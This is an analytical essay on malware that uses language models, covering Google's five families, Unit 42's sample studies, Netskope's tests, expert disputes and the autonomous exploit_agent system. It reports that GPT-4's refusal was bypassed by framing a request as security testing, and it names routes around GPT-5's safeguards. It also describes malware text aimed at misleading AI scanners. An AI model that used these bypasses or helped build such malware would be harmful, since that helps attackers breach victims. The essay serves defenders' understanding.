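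These are minimum figures. In practice, gpt-oss-20b takes up about 14 GB, partly because its developers didn't compress every part equally. Any model also needs extra memory while it works. Many office computers have a total of 8 or 16 GB of memory for everything the user is running. Downloading 14 GB would take about 19 minutes at 100 megabits per second, and the file would be about 1,400 times the size of PROMPTLOCK. Without a suitable graphics card, the model would also run slowly and keep the processor busy enough for some users to notice.

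Any model that malware brings to an ordinary PC is currently either too weak to write code reliably or hard to hide. This could change as small models improve, and they may already be able to do simpler tasks, such as choosing which of a few files looks valuable. Developers also increasingly run their own models, so some victims' computers already have a suitable one, which malware could use the way QUIETVAULT used online assistants.

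An attacker who rents or hijacks a server for the model avoids the size problem. The malware then needs no commercial key, and the prompts can stay on the server, where a search of the file won't find them. But the malware has to contact a machine that the attacker controls, as most backdoors do, and defenders can block that address or ask the hosting company to shut it down. The connection also doesn't blend in with ordinary traffic to a well-known AI service.

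On the victim's network, such a program could look much like the trojan Akamai described, which sends out a report and receives an order in return. Akamai acknowledged that a model might in theory be writing the orders, but thought the attackers had chosen the address as camouflage. In either case, the trojan's commands for stealing files, taking screenshots and adding user accounts would work the same way on the victim's computer.

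## The dispute over how dangerous this malware is

Google's November 2025 report supported both alarmed and relaxed readings. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) called malware that uses a model during an attack "nascent", but also wrote of "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Axios led with the first known use of AI-powered malware in a real attack and wrote that hackers were moving closer to using AI to "supercharge their attacks". Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica the same day that all five families were easy to detect and had no operational impact, under a headline that they "fail to work". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called progress "painfully slow".

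Google listed four of the five families because they consult a model while they run, and FRUITSHELL because it carries text for AI scanners. People may have written all of the code, so its faults aren't necessarily evidence of how badly models write malware. Goodin's article, however, treats all five as malware that AI had written. It also relies on Google's statement that it had seen no successful automation or breakthrough capabilities, but in Google's report that statement is about propaganda campaigns, not malware.

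### Did the five fail to work?

The headline is roughly right about PROMPTFLUX, which GTIG thought could not compromise a victim's device. PROMPTLOCK worked in the laboratory, but there is no sign that anyone has used it against a victim. Google saw the other three families used in operations, and the headline's accuracy about them depends on whether "work" refers to the whole program or only to the AI part.

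| Family | The whole program | The AI part |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | No evidence that its text ever misled a scanner |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Reached Ukrainian officials by email, with no confirmed theft | The model supplied commands, but at least one line was probably faulty |
| QUIETVAULT | Published secrets belonging to more than 1,700 people | Failed at least as often as it worked |

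QUIETVAULT alone shows that the headline is wrong about the programs, but it is much closer to the truth about their AI parts, because no documented case shows an AI part giving the attackers something they could not have got with ordinary code.

"No operational impact" is also ambiguous. It could mean that defenders needed no new kind of defence, which is mostly right, although QUIETVAULT gave companies a reason to start monitoring AI assistants. But if it means that the attackers achieved nothing, it is wrong, because QUIETVAULT's thefts led to the exposure of thousands of private repositories.

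Most of the experts O'Flaherty interviewed later that month agreed that companies had little reason to worry yet. Tony Gee called the discoveries "pretty minor". He was more concerned about attackers who phone a company's service desk and ask for a password reset, which he said could still put a massive company out of action for months. David Sancho thought relying on somebody else's model made malware more likely to fail and was a weak strategy for future strains too. Rik Ferguson, a vice-president at the security company Forescout, sounded more impressed. He said these were the first examples to show AI operating inside the sequence of steps that makes up an attack, though not the first AI-enabled malware. His point was about novelty, so it doesn't contradict Gee's view of the harm.

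### How many scanners caught them

Published VirusTotal results mostly support Goodin's claim that the malware was easy to detect, though the support is weaker for QUIETVAULT. The Cyber Express' *AI Malware Detected in the Wild as Threats Evolve* reported that 47 of 72 security tools (65 per cent) flagged PROMPTSTEAL and 29 of 62 (47 per cent) flagged QUIETVAULT. It also gave a figure of 50 of 72 (69 per cent), apparently for PROMPTLOCK.

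These figures are snapshots, and detection usually improves after a discovery becomes public. Md Raz said that no major antivirus product had detected PROMPTLOCK when his team uploaded it in August 2025. QUIETVAULT's detection rate had passed 50% by the time O'Flaherty's article appeared on 25 November.

These detection rates could also leave a company exposed, because it usually relies on one or two of these products, not all 72. According to The Cyber Express's figures, 25 tools missed PROMPTSTEAL months after Ukraine's computer emergency team had described it, and 33 missed QUIETVAULT. Some of those tools might still have stopped the malware once it ran, because a VirusTotal scan doesn't necessarily include all the behavioural detection a customer gets.

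Martin Kraemer told O'Flaherty that "more than a third" of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK, which is hard to reconcile with 69 per cent. He also said Google's researchers had described PROMPTLOCK as being in development and testing, but they wrote that about PROMPTFLUX. He may have been looking at PROMPTFLUX in both cases.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

The largest study on the sceptics' side came out on 25 August 2026. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 collected 405 different files with some connection to AI from VirusTotal, published research and the company's own analysis service, then looked for them in data from the company's customers. Only 12 of the files, or 3 per cent, had appeared on customers' protected computers. About 15 to 20 had appeared in separate data on files that customers' firewalls and security software had sent for analysis. Unit 42 reported that the company's products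 had blocked every attempt to deliver one of the files to a customer.

The 12 files belonged to five families, none of which is among Google's five.

| Family | Files | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a model helped write it |
| Recipe Lister, a backdoor posing as a recipe finder | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster, a backdoor posing as a Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write such delivery code |
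| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Earlier research linked it to an infection chain that used AI |
| A file imitating part of the security product 360 Total Security | 1 | Arrived alongside lures with AI branding |

Unit 42's text gives the number of FunkSec versions as seven, but its list of files has eight, which is the number needed to reach the total of 12. The pace of these builds alone is weak evidence of AI help, because a programmer can make a small change and build a new version in minutes.

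Unit 42 divided the other 97 per cent into three groups but didn't give the size of each. The largest was proof-of-concept and research code, which often targeted only the computer it ran on and produced detailed debugging messages that a real attacker would have turned off. Some of the ransomware in this group asked for payment to an address from which nobody could recover the money, much as PROMPTLOCK did. Another group was known samples that companies had uploaded to test their own defences. Unit 42 recognised these because one organisation would upload the same file repeatedly, often during office hours. The remaining group was ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product as bait.

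Unit 42's study is good evidence that the number of AI-related samples on VirusTotal is a poor measure of the number of attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about the malware Google described. Its data from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending 14 months before the study appeared. CERT-UA heard about the PROMPTSTEAL emails in July 2025. PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT both appeared in August, so the data could not have shown any QUIETVAULT victims, even if all of them were customers.

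The study covers only organisations that pay Palo Alto Networks for protection, and the company benefits from the finding that its products blocked everything. People without such software may have fared worse.

The 3 per cent is also difficult to interpret because Unit 42 gives no equivalent figure for ordinary malware, much of which never reaches a given company's customers either. The percentage depends heavily on how many researchers happen to upload their experiments. If they had uploaded another 405 files that never reached anyone, the share would have fallen to 1.5 per cent without any change in the number of attacks. The percentage also counts files rather than victims, and a single file can reach many organisations. Recipe Lister, one of the original 405 files, turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off about 9,600 alerts.

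Unit 42 searched for exact copies of each file using its digital fingerprint. This works for FunkSec, but it would miss most copies of a program that rewrote itself, as PROMPTFLUX was meant to do, because each version would have a new fingerprint.

Unit 42's broadest conclusion was that the AI component doesn't help malware evade detection. The 12 files can't support this for malware that calls a model, because Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the five families as calling one. Most are connected to AI through how somebody wrote or advertised them. The headline of SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* also goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the study didn't compare the success of malware made with and without AI.

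### Two programs that did call a model

In *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (March 2026), Unit 42 closely analyzed two programs that sent requests to OpenAI's models while running.

One was an information stealer that collected browser cookies, file lists and details of the computer. It made four kinds of request to GPT-3.5-Turbo:

- It asked for the name of a technique for avoiding detection, then wrote the name in a log without using the technique.
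- It did the same with the name of a technique for disguising its communications.
- It asked how long to wait, between one and five seconds, and did wait that long.
- It asked for a professional-sounding message and attached this to the stolen data.

The theft would have worked just as well without the AI integration, though the program's log described it as "100% operational". Unit 42 called it "AI theater" and thought defenders would probably notice the extra traffic. The program was set to send its stolen data to the computer it was running on, so it may only have been a test. A simple count of malware that calls a model would still include it alongside PROMPTSTEAL.

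The other program was a dropper for Sliver, a publicly available tool for simulating attacks. Before starting Sliver, the dropper sent GPT-4 a description of the computer, including its running programs and security software, to check whether it was safe to continue. In one recorded run, GPT-4 advised against continuing because a Microsoft monitoring tool was present, and the dropper did not start Sliver.

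Malware normally checks whether a computer is being monitored by using a fixed list of programs to avoid. An analyst can read such a list and learn what the malware avoids, whereas GPT-4's reasons aren't in the file. Unit 42 thought a model might also judge the combination of details better than a list would. But the dropper asks again after each refusal, which undermines the check. If GPT-4 wrongly approved a monitored computer 5 per cent of the time, a figure invented for illustration, and its answers were independent, the chance of at least one approval in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

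Like PROMPTSTEAL, this program is an exception to Unit 42's August claim that AI doesn't change how malicious code executes, because GPT-4's answer determined whether the dropper started Sliver. In March, Unit 42 said that it knew of no malware in real use that made such decisions with a model on the victim's own machine, and that attackers still found it very hard to put a model there.

### How reliably models write evasion code

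*The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025), by the network security company Netskope, tested whether malware could rely on a language model to write working code. Netskope first asked two OpenAI models for a script that would hide inside a Windows process and shut down security software. GPT-3.5-Turbo complied, but GPT-4 refused until Netskope presented the request as part of security testing.

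They then measured how often the models could write a script that detects whether it is running on a virtual machine, a check malware uses to avoid analysts. A script passed only if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

| Where the script ran | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware Workstation, a common virtual machine | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | Not reported |
| A virtual desktop in Amazon's cloud | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
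| An ordinary physical computer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Not reported |

The high scores on the physical computer are weak evidence that the scripts work, because a script that always answered "not virtual" would pass there every time. The other two rows show whether a script can detect a virtual machine, and the older models did badly on both. Netskope concluded that their code was too unreliable for attackers to depend on.

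Poor code is a weak reason to expect this malware to stay harmless, because GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 in Netskope's test on Amazon's virtual desktop. With only twenty attempts, GPT-5's true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent, and GPT-4's from about 5 to 36 per cent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-4 was more than two and a half years old when Netskope published its results, and GPT-5 has since had several successors.

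Netskope found that GPT-5's safeguards were considerably harder to get around. When the researchers asked it for the script to shut down security software, GPT-5 wrote a safer program that did not do what they wanted. This may hinder unattended malware more than a refusal would, since a program can easily detect a missing answer but not a harmless script that looks right. An attacker can avoid the problem by using an open model or by requesting code that looks innocent, as HONESTCUE's developer did.

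### Why self-rewriting may not matter much

Marcus Hutchins, who had criticised PROMPTFLUX when Google first described it, later questioned the use of AI to rewrite malware more broadly in an interview for the security company Expel (Scholes, 2026, *AI malware*). He said that the security industry had already responded to self-rewriting malware by moving to behavioural detection. He also said that criminals can buy rewriting tools that work very well without AI, so he saw no reason for them to adopt "a worse version of an existing technology".

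This argument holds even if models write good code, but only if the victim has behavioural detection. Walton said AI-written malware tended to be fast and to work where defences were missing, but was not usually very evasive.

Hutchins also tried using AI to write malware, both with his own expertise and as a beginner would. As a beginner, he mostly got programs that didn't work. Someone with moderate skill would get common techniques, which antivirus products already recognise. When he used his expertise, AI saved him a little time but produced nothing he could not have found himself.

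Hutchins disagrees with Unit 42 about beginners. Unit 42 wrote in March that AI lets less skilled attackers create working malware. Scholes doesn't say which models Hutchins used, and how much AI helps beginners probably changes with each generation of models. Scholes concludes that AI lets more attackers do more things cheaply, which is closer to Unit 42's view than to Hutchins's results as a beginner.

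Hutchins also doubted that malware could carry out attacks without human direction. He said that language models could not truly reason, and that somebody would have to build the surrounding system before malware could run an attack from start to finish. Scholes wrote that AI in real attacks still needed "a human in the loop". Expel last updated the article in October 2026, a month before Google reported that somebody had built such a system for part of an attack.

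### Google's forecast a year later

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) wrote that it was only starting to see malware that used AI during an attack, and expected more. In February 2026, GTIG still had not seen government-backed groups gain abilities that "fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) was describing a transition from "nascent" AI operations to "industrial-scale" use of models. Its main new example was a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw the developers do not yet know about. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale to bypass the second login step in a popular administration tool, though they would still have needed a valid password. GTIG told the developers about the flaw, which may have stopped the attack before it began.

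GTIG had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained many textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but they are weaker evidence of who found the flaw.

GTIG also reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for those flaws. Another group, probably linked to China, had used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. In September, GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that AI had helped attackers' operations.

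Almost none of this is malware that carries a prompt to the victim's computer. If Google's forecast is about that kind of program, it has come true only in a small way, with a few additions such as PROMPTSPY and RatHat, and Beaumont's "painfully slow" still describes the progress fairly well. Attackers' use of AI in their intrusions has grown much faster, so the forecast has come true quickly if it covers that use.

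### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The report's main example was exploit_agent, a system of several AI agents that Google found on an attacker's exposed server. The agents used leading commercial models and models running locally.

exploit_agent watches popular web applications for security updates. When one appears, it compares the code before and after the change to work out what flaw the developers have fixed. It then writes an exploit for that flaw and runs it, without asking a person. The targets are websites whose owners haven't yet installed the update.

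The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server. One script removed web shells that rival attackers had left. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google judged the operators to be Russian-speaking from Russian-language comments and did not name a group or state. The victims' data suggested that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Help Net Security reported that a comment in the configuration file labelled the work a "pilot", so it may have been at an early stage.

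Otto wrote that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion, but Google claimed this only for finding and exploiting the flaw. A person may have run the other scripts afterwards. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gave no number of victims and didn't establish that an exploit written by the system had led to the data theft. It also notes that exploit_agent works from flaws that developers have already fixed, which is easier than discovering new ones.

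Even so, it is a more serious development than any of the five families. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that it was the first case her group had identified of an attacker automating every step from finding a flaw to gaining access. She also described agents that try several routes and correct their own errors within seconds or minutes.

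The danger comes mainly from speed. A company that installs updates seven days after their release is exposed for two days if attackers take five days to write an exploit, but for almost all seven if exploit_agent writes one in two hours. The risk rises even if the exploit is no harder to detect. Hutchins doesn't address speed when he says that volume was never a limitation for malware, because criminals already controlled millions of machines.

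Other attacks in the second half of 2026 fit the same pattern. Information Age describes an August campaign in which attackers used models to test known flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, and to compile lists of targets. They then attacked hundreds of organisations. Help Net Security reports that the FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, an openly available system of AI agents for security testing that attackers had used since at least August against targets including banks, governments and hospitals.

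AI output that doesn't work can also waste defenders' time. After PHP's developers fixed two serious flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, most of them useless and probably written by models. People still had to check them, and checking 300 at half an hour each would take 150 hours.

Google also counted 22 zero-day flaws under attack in August, compared with about 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. These figures are harder to connect to AI because August is a single high month, the press accounts don't give the number of flaws that a model helped to find, and exploit_agent targets flaws that are no longer zero-days.

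A study like Unit 42's would miss exploit_agent almost entirely, because the models and prompts stay on the attacker's side. The victim's server receives only an exploit and perhaps a web shell, which may look the same as a person's work. Searches of VirusTotal for API keys would also miss it unless somebody uploaded the attacker's own files. GTIG says that current systems "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that defenders can recognise, but it expects them to become stealthier. Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed, so a more careful operator could run a similar system without being counted.
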